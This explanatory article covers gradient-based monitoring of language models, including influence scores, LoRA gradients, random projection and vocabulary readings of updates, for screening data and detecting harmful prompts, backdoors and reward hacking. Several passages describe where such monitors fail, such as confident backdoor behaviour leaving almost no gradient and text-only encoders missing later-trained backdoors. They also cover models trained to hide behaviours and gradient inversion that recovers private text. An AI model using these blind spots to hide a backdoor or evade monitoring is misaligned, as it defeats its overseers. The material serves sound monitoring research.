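# Reading what a model would learn from an input: gradients and influence scores as monitoring signals

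## What an update is and what it contains

Gradient-based monitoring examines how a neural network handles an input by calculating how training on that input would change the network, without having to do the training. The calculation gives a direction of change for each adjustable number in the network. Researchers compare these directions to screen training data, flag harmful prompts, look for backdoors (behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input) and catch reward hacking, where a model earns a high training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task.

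A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, mostly in matrices, and they stay fixed from one input to the next unless someone trains the model further. Activations are the internal values the network computes while processing an input, so they differ from input to input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of activations for each token.

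Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and the loss is that measure. For language models it is typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, as Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, set out. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the parameters is the per-example gradient. It has one entry for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A plain training step therefore moves the parameters a short way against the gradient:

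new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Ordinary training averages the gradient over a batch of examples before taking each step. A would-be update is the change that one step on a single input would cause, computed but not applied.

Computing a gradient for an input requires a target, which the loss compares with the model's output. Whoever computes the update chooses this target, which can be a correct label, a particular answer, or a score to push up or down. The choice matters a good deal, even in a very small model.

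### A model with two weights

A logistic model multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products to get a score called the logit, and converts the logit into a probability that the label is 1. With weights (0.5, −0.25) and input (2, 4), the logit is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, and the probability is 0.5.

The gradient of the loss for this model is (probability − label) × input. If the true label is 1, the bracket equals −0.5 and the gradient is (−1, −2). If the true label is 0, the bracket equals 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). The model's activations are identical in both cases, but the two updates point in opposite directions.

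| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability minus label | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Weights after a step of size 0.1 | (0.6, −0.05) | (0.4, −0.45) |
| Probability for (2, 4) after the step | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Logit for (1, −1) after the step (0.75 before) | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Language models behave the same way. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares sentences that could continue with either "he" or "she". The model's activations just before that word are the same whichever word follows, but the gradients differ because the loss depends on which word follows. A monitor that reads only those activations, such as an activation probe (a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations), cannot detect that difference.

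The last row of the table shows (1, −1), an input the model was not trained on. Its logit is 0.75 with the original weights and 0.65 after one step on (2, 4) with label 1. The step made the model less likely to answer 1 for (1, −1), although it made that answer more likely for (2, 4).

Someone with a would-be update can use it to answer two questions. One is what kind of input produced it, which they can investigate by comparing the input's gradient with the gradients of inputs whose kind they already know, for instance by taking the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). With label 1, the input (1, −1) has a gradient of about (−0.32, 0.32), and its dot product with (−1, −2) is −0.32, so the two examples pull the weights in opposing directions. With label 0, its gradient is about (0.68, −0.68) and the dot product is +0.68, so they pull the weights in broadly the same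 direction. The similarity between two updates therefore depends on the targets as well as the inputs.

The other question is what else would change if the model learned from this input. In the example, the logit of (1, −1) would drop by 0.1. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) describes a model trained on handwritten digits. One large training step on an image of a "4" made the model more inclined to answer "4" when shown a "9", but hardly changed its predictions for a "0". Ren remarks that similarity measured by gradients usually agrees with what looks similar to people. Influence scores build on this use of gradients to estimate how a chosen behaviour would change if one training example were given more or less weight.

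For the logistic model, the predicted change in the logit is exact because the logit depends linearly on the weights. For a deep network, it is an approximation that ignores curvature. Ren argues that the neglected terms shrink with the square of the step size, so they hardly matter for a single small step but can matter over a long training run.

A monitor that uses updates to sort inputs into kinds usually produces one score per input. The standard measure of how well such a score works is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC covers all thresholds, and Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, recommends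 it for comparing models when the data are roughly balanced. Harmful inputs are usually rare, though, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### Error signal times activation

The logistic gradient is the product of the model's error and its input. The gradient of every linear layer in a large network also combines an error with an input. A linear layer multiplies its incoming activations, a, by a weight matrix W. After the loss is computed, backpropagation works through the layers in reverse order and calculates an error signal, δ, for each one. The error signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output, so it shows how small changes in the output would affect the loss. For a single token, the entry of the weight gradient in row i and column j is δᵢ × aⱼ.

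Suppose a layer with two outputs receives an activation of (2, 4) and an error signal of (−0.5, 0.2). Its gradient is a matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (0.4, 0.8). The second row is −0.4 times the first, so the matrix has only one independent row, which means it has rank 1.

A prompt has many tokens, and the gradient of the layer is the sum of their contributions:

gradient of W = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + … + δₙaₙᵀ

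Here n is the number of tokens, and each product is a rank-1 matrix like the one above. The sum therefore has rank at most n, so specifying the gradient for a short prompt takes far fewer numbers than the layer has weights. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, but 20 pairs of vectors, or about 164,000 numbers, fully specify its gradient for a 20-token prompt.

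Katz and colleagues checked the rank on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, using 100 prompts and a loss on the final prediction only. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time. In the last layer it was 1, because only the final token still affects the prediction there, so every other token has an error signal of zero. Most tokens had error signals close to zero throughout the network, so the token count also overstates how many tokens matter. In the larger GPT2-xl, the sizeable error signals were on the tokens naming the prompt's subject in the early layers, and on the last token at around the second quarter of the layers.

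What does each factor contribute? Suppose the model takes a step of size η on one token, and a new input then reaches the same layer with activation a′. The layer's output for the new input changes by

−η × δ × (a · a′)

The error signal determines the direction of the change, and the activation a determines which inputs it affects and how strongly. Inputs whose activations resemble a get the full change, those orthogonal to a get none, and those with a negative dot product with a get the reverse change. The output for (1, −1) fell because that input's dot product with (2, 4) is −2, which gives a change of −0.1 × −0.5 × −2 = −0.1.

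At the model's output, the error signal for each possible token is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if that token is the target. If the model already gives the target a probability of 0.99, the error for that token is −0.01 and the update is correspondingly small. The later layers' weights transform the error signal as it passes back to earlier layers, so there it also depends on how the rest of the network uses each layer's output. Katz and colleagues describe the effect on the two-matrix blocks inside a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) as "imprint and shift". In the first matrix, the update adds or subtracts copies of the incoming activations, which changes how strongly the block responds to similar activations. In the second, it shifts the block's output towards the new target.

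The activation factor carries a lot of detail about the input. The clearest evidence comes from privacy research, where an attacker sees only the gradients that a participant sends during shared training. Recovering the input from the gradient of a single example can be trivial. If a layer has a bias (a constant added to its output), the gradient of the bias is the error signal (Bouros and Liavas, 2026, *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*), so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. In the logistic example, (−1, −2) divided by −0.5 is (2, 4). For a batch, the same division gives a weighted mixture of the inputs, and the rank of the gradient typically reveals how many there were.

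Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, recovered text from language models this way. Their method checks which token embeddings in the vocabulary (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) lie in the space that the gradient spans. It then uses the next layer's gradient to help assemble those tokens into sentences. On models including GPT-2 and Llama-2, it reconstructed batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. The method requires the batch to contain fewer tokens in total than the layer has dimensions. With more tokens, the gradient approaches full rank and reconstruction gets worse (*SOMP*, 2026). For monitoring, this means that a stored gradient of a short prompt may be about as sensitive as the prompt itself.

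For one linear layer and single tokens, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the error signals times the dot product of the activations. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to avoid building the full gradients. For longer inputs, one sums these products over pairs of tokens, and for the whole network, over layers as well. Two inputs with nearly identical activations can therefore produce unrelated or opposed updates. In the extreme case, the same input appears with two different labels. The dot product of the input (2, 4) with itself is 20, but the errors for label 1 and label 0 multiply to −0.25, so the dot product of the two gradients is −5. The length of a gradient also depends on both factors, so a long gradient may mean that the model was badly wrong or merely that the activations were large.

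### Which parameters, and which kind of step

A gradient can be taken with respect to any chosen parameters, and in practice these are often a small set added to the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The inner width of the two matrices could be as small as one or two, where the original matrix had a full rank of 12,288.

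A LoRA gradient keeps the two-factor form, but the gradient for B is the error signal times the activation after A has compressed it to a few numbers, which loses some detail about the input. B starts at zero, and the gradient for A is zero as long as B is zero, so the first step changes only B.

The update also depends on the optimiser. Most large models train with Adam, which blends each gradient with earlier ones and rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients. A step under Adam can therefore point in quite a different direction from the plain gradient, and Katz and colleagues note that the rescaling also changes the rank. Ding and colleagues used repeated retraining to measure how much each training example contributed to a model's performance, first under plain gradient descent and then under Adam. The correlation between the two sets of values was only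 0.06. Noise may explain some of the disagreement, since these measurements are unstable for single examples. Still, the plain gradient is more reliable for describing an input than for predicting its effect in a real training run.

### Gradients with respect to the input

Many readers will know gradients from a different use, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. To make one, a researcher differentiates the score of a class with respect to each pixel, holding the parameters fixed. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes the result as how much difference a tiny change in each pixel would make to the score. For text, a common variant multiplies each token's embedding by the corresponding gradient to get an importance score per token.

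In the logistic model, the derivative of the logit with respect to the input is the weights, (0.5, −0.25), for any input. Raising the first input number raises the score, and raising the second lowers it half as fast. The derivative of the same logit with respect to the weights is the input, (2, 4). A saliency map describes the effect of editing this input while the model stays fixed. A would-be update describes a change to the model itself, so unlike a saliency map, it has consequences for other inputs.

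An image network typically applies the same weights at every location in the picture, so its weight gradient is a sum over locations, just as a language model's is a sum over tokens. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses this sum to interpret several kinds of saliency map as measures of how much each location contributes to a training step. A prompt's gradient can be split by token in the same way, and the size of each token's error signal times its activation shows which words would account for most of the change to the weights.

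## Computing an update for one input in a large model

The calculation is the same for a large model as for the two-weight one, but the result is far too big to store in full. Researchers therefore usually compute gradients for only some of the parameters, then compress and rescale them. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a recipe that several later methods follow. To find fine-tuning data for a particular task, it computes gradients for LoRA matrices only, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and compares the results by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

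### Choosing the target

When the input is a training example, the obvious target is the answer that comes with it. The gradient then gives the update that fine-tuning would make, which is what someone screening data wants to know. Xia and colleagues average the loss over the answer tokens only. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) do the same in *Influcoder*, arguing that answer-only gradients are more informative. The prompt still affects the gradient, because the model computes the answer's activations from it.

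A deployed model usually has no correct answer to compare with, so its own output can serve as the target. The output is always available, needs no labelling, and ties the update to what the model did. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's written reasoning as the target. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses the confidence that a model states in its answer.

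Another option is a fixed reply, such as the "Sure" that the prompt-screening method GradSafe pairs with every prompt. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and any difference between two gradients must come from the prompts. With varied replies, the form of the answer also has a large effect on the gradient. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including True/False, lettered options and JSON. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different types of format had a similarity of about zero. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

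Xia and colleagues concluded that their method finds examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target task. Kim and colleagues reexamined the selected data and found that, for a multiple-choice target, lettered answers were 3.7 times as common there as in the full pool. So if a monitor uses the model's own outputs as targets, two prompts may look alike only because the model answered both with a single letter. Using the same fixed reply for every prompt removes this problem, but the update is then computed for an answer the model might never give.

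Some behaviours, such as flattery, have no single text that could serve as a target, so *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses scores instead. The method samples several replies to a prompt and uses another language model to rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour. It then weights each reply's log-probability gradient according to how the reply's score compares with the group's average. The weighted sum is a direction in which the parameters could move to make the behaviour more common. Each prompt requires generating and rating several replies.

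### Confident outputs leave almost no gradient

Using the model's own output as the target has a serious weakness, because the error is very small when the model is confident. For a target token with probability p, the error at the output has size 1 − p, so it is 500 times smaller at p = 0.999 (0.001) than at p = 0.5 (0.5).

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, write the loss in a form that separates this factor from the rest of the gradient. If f is the log-odds of the target, log(p / (1 − p)), then the loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and

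gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of f

The first factor approaches zero as the model becomes certain, but the gradient of f may not. A model that gives a backdoor response with probability 0.999 has almost nothing left to learn from that response, so the update from its own output is smallest for the behaviour it has learned most thoroughly. In a long reply, the few uncertain tokens dominate. For example, if 95 tokens have probability 0.999 and five have probability 0.5, those five account for about 96% of the total error at the output.

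One remedy is to differentiate the log-odds instead of the loss. Park and colleagues do this and keep 1 − p as a separate factor. Another is to choose a target to which the model assigns low probability, such as a refusal when the model complied, since the error for that target is close to 1. In both cases, the gradient is no longer the update that training on the actual output would cause.

Averaging over many sampled outputs doesn't help, because the average tends to zero for every input. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero:

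sum of p(y) × gradient of log p(y) = sum of gradients of p(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the average gradient of the log-probability over the model's own samples. In the logistic model, suppose the probability of label 1 is 0.9. The error is −0.1 when the sampled label is 1 and 0.9 when it is 0, so the average error is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Each sample has a nonzero gradient, but the gradients average to zero because the rare large errors cancel the common small ones.

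Weighting the samples by a score stops their gradients from cancelling, but the result still depends on the model's confidence. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) shows that the derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). If label 1 scores 1 and label 0 scores 0, the gradient of the expected score is p(1 − p) times the input, which is 0.25 times the input at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 times the input at p = 0.999. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a general version for a model whose attempts end in success, a fallback answer or an error. When any of these outcomes has probability p, the gradient of the expected reward is at most a constant times 1 − p. In practice, if a model shows a behaviour so reliably that all its sampled replies get the same score, no reply differs from the group's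 average and the gradient is zero.

### Choosing the parameters

Even researchers who use the gradient for most of the network often exclude the embedding table and the output layer. A token's row in the embedding table gets a gradient only if that token occurs in the text, so similarity between these gradients largely measures shared vocabulary. Kim and colleagues exclude both tables for this reason, and Kachler and colleagues exclude them because they consider them noisy. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* instead uses only the gradient at the input embeddings, which makes it feasible to search large pretraining corpora. That gradient carries information from the whole network because the error signal has passed back through every layer. But unless the output layer shares the same table, the gradients of two texts with no token in common have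 a dot product of zero.

The usual compromise is to compute the gradient only for LoRA matrices. Xia and colleagues report that in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, this gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the full one. Using fewer layers can also help. Wang and colleagues got better detection from LoRA matrices on five selected layers than on all layers, and the runtime fell from 10.2 minutes to 2.8. Using the full set of weights took 120 minutes.

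However, freshly added LoRA matrices may not give useful gradients. Xia and colleagues first trained theirs on a random 5% of the data, then used the resulting gradients to choose examples for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on those examples averaged 49.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for randomly chosen examples. Choosing examples with gradients from the original model, without this warm-up, gave 46.2. The warm-up may not explain the whole difference, because the warmed-up version also adjusted its gradients for the Adam optimiser, which the other version could not do.

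The gradients can come from a different model than the one that will be trained. Xia and colleagues used Llama-2 7B to choose data for a 13-billion-parameter model and a model from a different family, and both did better than with randomly chosen data. Even a 14-million-parameter model was used to choose useful data for much larger ones. A small substitute can be good enough for describing data, but it is much less suitable for studying how a particular model handles an input, since a backdoor in the large model would not show up in the small model's gradients.

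### Compressing the gradient

The main reason to compress gradients is to save storage. A full gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, takes 14 GB, about as much as the model itself. A compressed gradient of 8,192 numbers, at 4 bytes each, takes about 33 KB. The table also gives totals for 270,000 examples, roughly the size of the pool that Xia and colleagues searched.

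| What is stored | One example | 270,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All 7 billion entries, 2 bytes each | 14 GB | 3.8 million GB |
| LoRA entries (2% of that number), 2 bytes each | 0.28 GB | 76,000 GB |
| 8,192 projected numbers, 4 bytes each | 33 KB | 9 GB |

Their actual store took 17.7 GB, which is what 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each come to for four saved versions of the model.

For short inputs, storing each layer's error signals and activations instead of the matrix also saves space without approximation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes less space if the text has fewer than 2,048 tokens. But comparing two inputs stored this way requires going through every pair of tokens, so building the matrices takes less computation for long texts or large numbers of comparisons.

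The usual lossy method is random projection. Each number in the compressed vector is a sum of all the gradient's entries with randomly chosen plus and minus signs. Suppose we compress two gradients using the same random signs, then multiply a number in one compressed vector by the corresponding number in the other. The product contains every entry of one gradient times every entry of the other. Terms that pair different positions are as likely to be added as subtracted, so they cancel on average. Terms that pair the same position are always added, because their random signs match, and their sum is the dot product of the two gradients.

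The first section's gradients (−1, −2) and (−0.32, 0.32) show this on a small scale. Their dot product is −0.32. With the signs (+, +), they compress to −3 and 0, and the product is 0. With the signs (+, −), they compress to 1 and −0.64, and the product is −0.64. The average of the two products is −0.32. (The other two sign patterns give the same products again.)

A real projection samples only some of the possible sign patterns, so it introduces some error. For the cosine of two unrelated gradients, the typical error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of patterns, or 0.011 for 8,192 patterns and 0.03 for 1,024, regardless of how many parameters the model has. Differences between cosines smaller than this error mean little. Xia and colleagues tried projections with 1,024 to 8,192 patterns. All of them beat random selection, and larger ones did better.

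A full table of signs for 7 billion parameters and 8,192 outputs would have 57 trillion entries, so software generates the signs as needed or uses a scheme that needs less computation. Kim and colleagues used one called CountSketch, which randomly assigns each gradient entry a sign and one of 16,384 bins, then adds up the signed entries in each bin.

These guarantees cover dot products and distances between gradients. Many influence scores also place the inverse of the Hessian between the two gradients. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that projection changes the matrix to be inverted, so the usual guarantee no longer applies. They prove that exact scores need at least as many dimensions as the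 rank of the curvature matrix, which typically grows with the number of training examples. Adding a constant to the matrix's diagonal, a standard way to stabilise the inversion, can greatly reduce this requirement. The projection size and this constant then need tuning together, and a larger projection doesn't always give better scores.

### Comparing directions instead of sizes

Xia and colleagues found that selecting data by dot product strongly favoured short answers and led to markedly worse models. When the loss is an average over tokens, the tokens' gradients partly cancel, so longer answers have smaller gradients. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by the gradient norms, and most of the later methods described here use it too.

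Dividing a gradient by its length discards information, since the length depends partly on how wrong the model was. It also hides how unreliable the direction of a tiny gradient can be. Suppose a calculation adds a random error of length 0.001 to every gradient, at right angles to the true direction. The cosine between the computed and true gradients stays above 0.9999 if the true gradient has length 0.5, but falls to 0.71 if it has length 0.001. After normalisation both computed gradients have length 1, so the stored vectors don't show which direction is reliable. The original length is therefore worth storing as a separate number, so that a monitor can set aside inputs whose gradients are too small to compare.

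Numerical precision can produce errors of this kind. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, 0.999 rounds to 1, so a loss computed entirely in that format would give no error signal. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 32-bit arithmetic and switched off random dropout when they needed to measure very small changes in loss.

A single example's gradient is also noisy in another way, because it mixes what the example has in common with others of its kind and what is peculiar to it. Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing the average cosine between two datasets by the geometric mean of the average cosines within each. If examples within each dataset have an average cosine of only 0.04, two datasets with the same underlying direction would also have a raw cosine of 0.04 with each other. Two datasets with a low raw cosine may therefore have closely aligned underlying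 directions. The correction requires sets of examples, so it can't be applied to a single new prompt. Averaging many labelled examples into one reference gradient reduces the noise in the reference, but the prompt's own gradient remains as noisy as before.

### Cost, access and software

In a forward pass, each linear layer does one large matrix multiplication. In a backward pass it does two, one to send the error signal to the layer below and one to form the weight gradient. A full gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, including the initial forward pass. With LoRA, the second multiplication in the backward pass becomes very small, so the total falls to about two forward passes. If the chosen parameters are all in the upper layers, backpropagation can stop early, which reduces the computation further. An activation probe adds almost no computation to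 the forward pass that the model runs anyway.

Xia and colleagues took 48 hours to compute the gradients on one A100 graphics processor. That is about 0.64 seconds per example, or 0.16 seconds for each of the four saved versions of the model. Ranking the whole pool against a new task then took less than a minute. A data screener can reuse the same gradients for many searches, but a monitor on live traffic has to run a backward pass on every new input.

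Computing an update also requires the model's weights, or a service that runs the backward pass. Text replies and token probabilities are not enough. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, wrote that outside assessments were mostly limited to sending inputs and reading outputs, and listed gradient analysis among the techniques that require more access. They also describe an intermediate arrangement that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without being able to copy its parameters, which would be enough to compute updates. Without such access, an outside evaluator can still take gradients from an open model, but only as a substitute for those of the model being evaluated.

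Ordinary training software adds up the gradients of a batch, so getting a separate gradient for each example takes extra tools. Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, collects gradients from a saved model, normalises and projects them, and stores them on disk for nearest-neighbour searches. It can keep one gradient per text or one per token, and it can restrict collection to LoRA matrices. If the queries are known in advance, it can instead score each example as soon as its gradient is computed and then discard the gradient, which avoids lossy compression.

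dattri-LLM collects the activations and error signals from backward passes that an existing training program already runs, without changes to the training loop. This makes it well suited to watching examples during training, since most of the computation has already happened. For each layer and operation, the library estimates whether the factors or the full matrix would be cheaper and uses the cheaper form. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competing library, and ran it on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 processors.

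Influcoder avoids the backward pass for new inputs. Kachler and colleagues compute LoRA gradients for a sample of texts, then use them to train an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a vector. The training makes the cosines between these vectors rank texts as the gradients do. The encoder has 68 million parameters and was 35 times faster than LoGra, an efficient gradient method, on a target model with 4 billion parameters. In a test of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000, its average precision was 0.65, compared with 0.66 for LESS and 0.54 for the same encoder before this training. It took about two minutes, plus four minutes for setup, while LESS took 80 minutes.

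Performance dropped sharply on kinds of data absent from the encoder's training, which is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. The encoder also takes only the text as input, so if someone later trains a backdoor into the target model, the encoder will still produce the same vectors even though the target model's gradients may have changed.

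## Translating an update into words

A similarity score can flag an input, but it doesn't show what the model would learn from it. Researchers have tried to make updates readable by turning them into lists of tokens, splitting them into components people can name, and training language models to describe them. The token lists came first. As far as Katz and colleagues knew, *Backward Lens* was the first work to project a language model's gradients onto its vocabulary.

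### From a gradient to a list of tokens

The method extends the logit lens, a technique for reading activations. A language model's last operation multiplies an activation by an output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this operation to an activation from an earlier layer and ranks the tokens by score. The same operation works on any vector of the right length, including vectors from the backward pass.

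In GPT2-medium, applying the lens to the whole gradient of a feed-forward matrix would produce 4,096 lists, one per neuron, which is too many to read. But the gradient is a sum in which each token contributes the product of two vectors, an error signal and an activation. Katz and colleagues project one vector from each pair, so a six-token prompt needs only six lists per matrix.

The lens works on only one vector in each pair because the two differ in length. The first matrix of a feed-forward block typically makes the activation four times longer, and the second returns it to its original length. The lens needs vectors of the original length, so it works on the activations entering the first matrix and the error signals at the output of the second. It doesn't work on the error signals at the output of the first matrix or the activations entering the second, which determine when the change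 to the second matrix takes effect.

For the second matrix, the tokens that a training step would promote are at the bottom of the list. Suppose a model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.7, "Madrid" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1, and the target is "Paris". The errors at the output are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Backpropagation multiplies each error by the vector for that token in the output matrix and adds up the results:

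0.7 × Barcelona + 0.2 × Madrid − 0.9 × Paris

The lens ranks "Paris" last for this vector. Training subtracts the gradient, which adds the "Paris" vector and removes some of the "Barcelona" vector. The connections that bypass each transformer block carry the same vector back to earlier layers, so the target shows up in many of them.

The effect on a feed-forward block is easiest to see if the same input arrives again after a step of size η. Let a be the activation entering the block, h the longer activation between the two matrices, and δ the error signal of whichever matrix is changing:

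change in neuron j of the first matrix = −η × δⱼ × (a · a)

change in neuron j's contribution to the block's output = −η × hⱼ² × δ

In the first matrix, δⱼ can be positive or negative, so the update makes some neurons respond more strongly to the input and others less. In the second matrix, hⱼ² is never negative, so every active neuron moves the output in the same direction, away from δ and towards the target. The "imprint and shift" account of how training stores an edit is based on this arithmetic.

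### Changing Barcelona to Paris

One example in *Backward Lens* uses the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", which GPT2-medium continues with "Barcelona". The target is "Paris". The table gives the readings for layer 14 of 24.

| Prompt token | Tokens nearest the activation entering the first matrix | Length of error signal at the second matrix | Tokens the step would promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | the | 0.029 | Paris |
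| ion | fall, fish, wood | 0.035 | France |
| el | Cruz, McC, Esp | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | football, golf, alongside | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | Team, team, a | 0.165 | Paris, Copenhagen |

In the row for "for", the step would imprint an activation close to "team" and shift the output towards "Paris". The error signal at "Messi" is just as large, but its list contains only word fragments. A reader who looked only at the legible rows would miss one of the two largest parts of the update.

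For the same edit in Llama-2 7B, the tokens ranked highest at the last position also show what the step would remove. They include "Barcelona" and "Argentina", which were the model's first and second choices. Across 100 prompts, in most layers of the GPT-2 models and Llama-2, the target ranked among the least likely tokens in the error signal at the last position. The pattern was weaker in the first few layers, where the logit lens is also less reliable for activations.

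"Paris" is expected in these lists because the researchers chose it as the target. The other entries would be more informative to a monitor, such as the answers the step would suppress, related words like "France", and the positions of the largest error signals.

Short vectors are also easy to misread. The lens gives a list even for a vector of zeros, because the model's final normalisation adds a constant. In GPT2-medium, that list has "the" and "and" near the top and "VIDIA" and "advertisement" at the bottom. Gradient neurons close to zero give nearly the same list. Katz and colleagues found that the target appeared more often when they scaled the vectors to a standard length before applying the lens. But scaling also hides which parts of the update are negligible, so a reader needs the original lengths next to the lists.

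### Editing with a forward pass alone

If the account is right, it should be possible to edit the model without a backward pass. Katz and colleagues tested this on GPT2-xl. They ran the prompt once, took the last token's activation at the second matrix of layer 35, multiplied it by the output vector for the target token, and added the scaled result to the matrix.

Across 1,000 handmade edits, the model gave the new answer to the original prompt 99.4% of the time, up from 0.4% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer achieved 100%, and ROME, an established editing method, also 99.4%. On paraphrases of the prompt, the handmade edits succeeded 41.6% of the time, compared with 46.1% for fine-tuning and 71.9% for ROME.

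The similar scores for the handmade edit and fine-tuning are good evidence that the account captures much of what training does to that layer, but weaker evidence that the model has learned a fact. The researchers caution that such scores may not distinguish editing knowledge from just shifting the output, because the scores don't fully measure the effect on similar prompts.

### Splitting updates into named components

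Token lists describe one input at a time, but a reviewer of training data may want to know what a model would learn from a whole collection. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, looked for gradient directions that many examples share. The method computes a LoRA gradient for each of 5,000 training examples on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, rescales the gradients to correct for curvature, and compresses each one to 6,800 numbers. It then finds 500 directions, called atoms, so that each gradient is approximately the sum of a few atoms. A person names an atom by looking at the examples that use it most.

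Few of the atoms were coherent. Rosser measured coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of an atom's top 20 examples. Coherence exceeded 0.5 for five atoms and was below 0.1 for 457. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. They grouped examples by type of task and hardly at all by topic, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that answer format has a large effect on gradients. A reviewer looking for examples about a dangerous subject may therefore find no atom for it.

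The names can also be misleading. Rosser's "refusal" atoms come from examples in which the model asks for missing input, with a reply like "Please provide the input", rather than declines a harmful request.

Other work starts with a feature the researcher has already named. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) trains a small network to compress a gradient into a single number for a chosen change between German articles and then turn that number back into a weight update. The method uses gradients for an alternative article because the model was often very confident of the correct one.

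Finished LoRA updates can also be split into readable parts. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) automatically labels directions in a LoRA trained for reasoning. One responds to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics, though the paper describes the examples it shows as cherry-picked. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) builds the separation into training. Each part of its LoRA has one direction that detects a condition in the input and another that it adds to the output, and only a few parts are active at once. Researchers can therefore inspect the condition and the effect separately, but only for models trained this way.

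### Training a model to describe weight changes

A written description could cover behaviour that no single token or label captures. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained thousands of small LoRA updates whose content they knew, then trained one further LoRA, the adapter, to make any of the altered models describe its own change. In one experiment, each update made the model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only if the message began with a secret code. The adapter trained on 4,660 of these updates and had to name the topic for 100 others. In a second experiment, the updates came from news stories and the adapter had to give the headline they shared. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

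| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, same question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did well on its own kind of update and was nearly useless on the other. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models, which is about what guessing would achieve. A method can therefore identify a backdoor's hidden behaviour and still give no clue to its trigger.

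In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got broader results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a more varied set of nearly 700 altered models. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess to them. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool.

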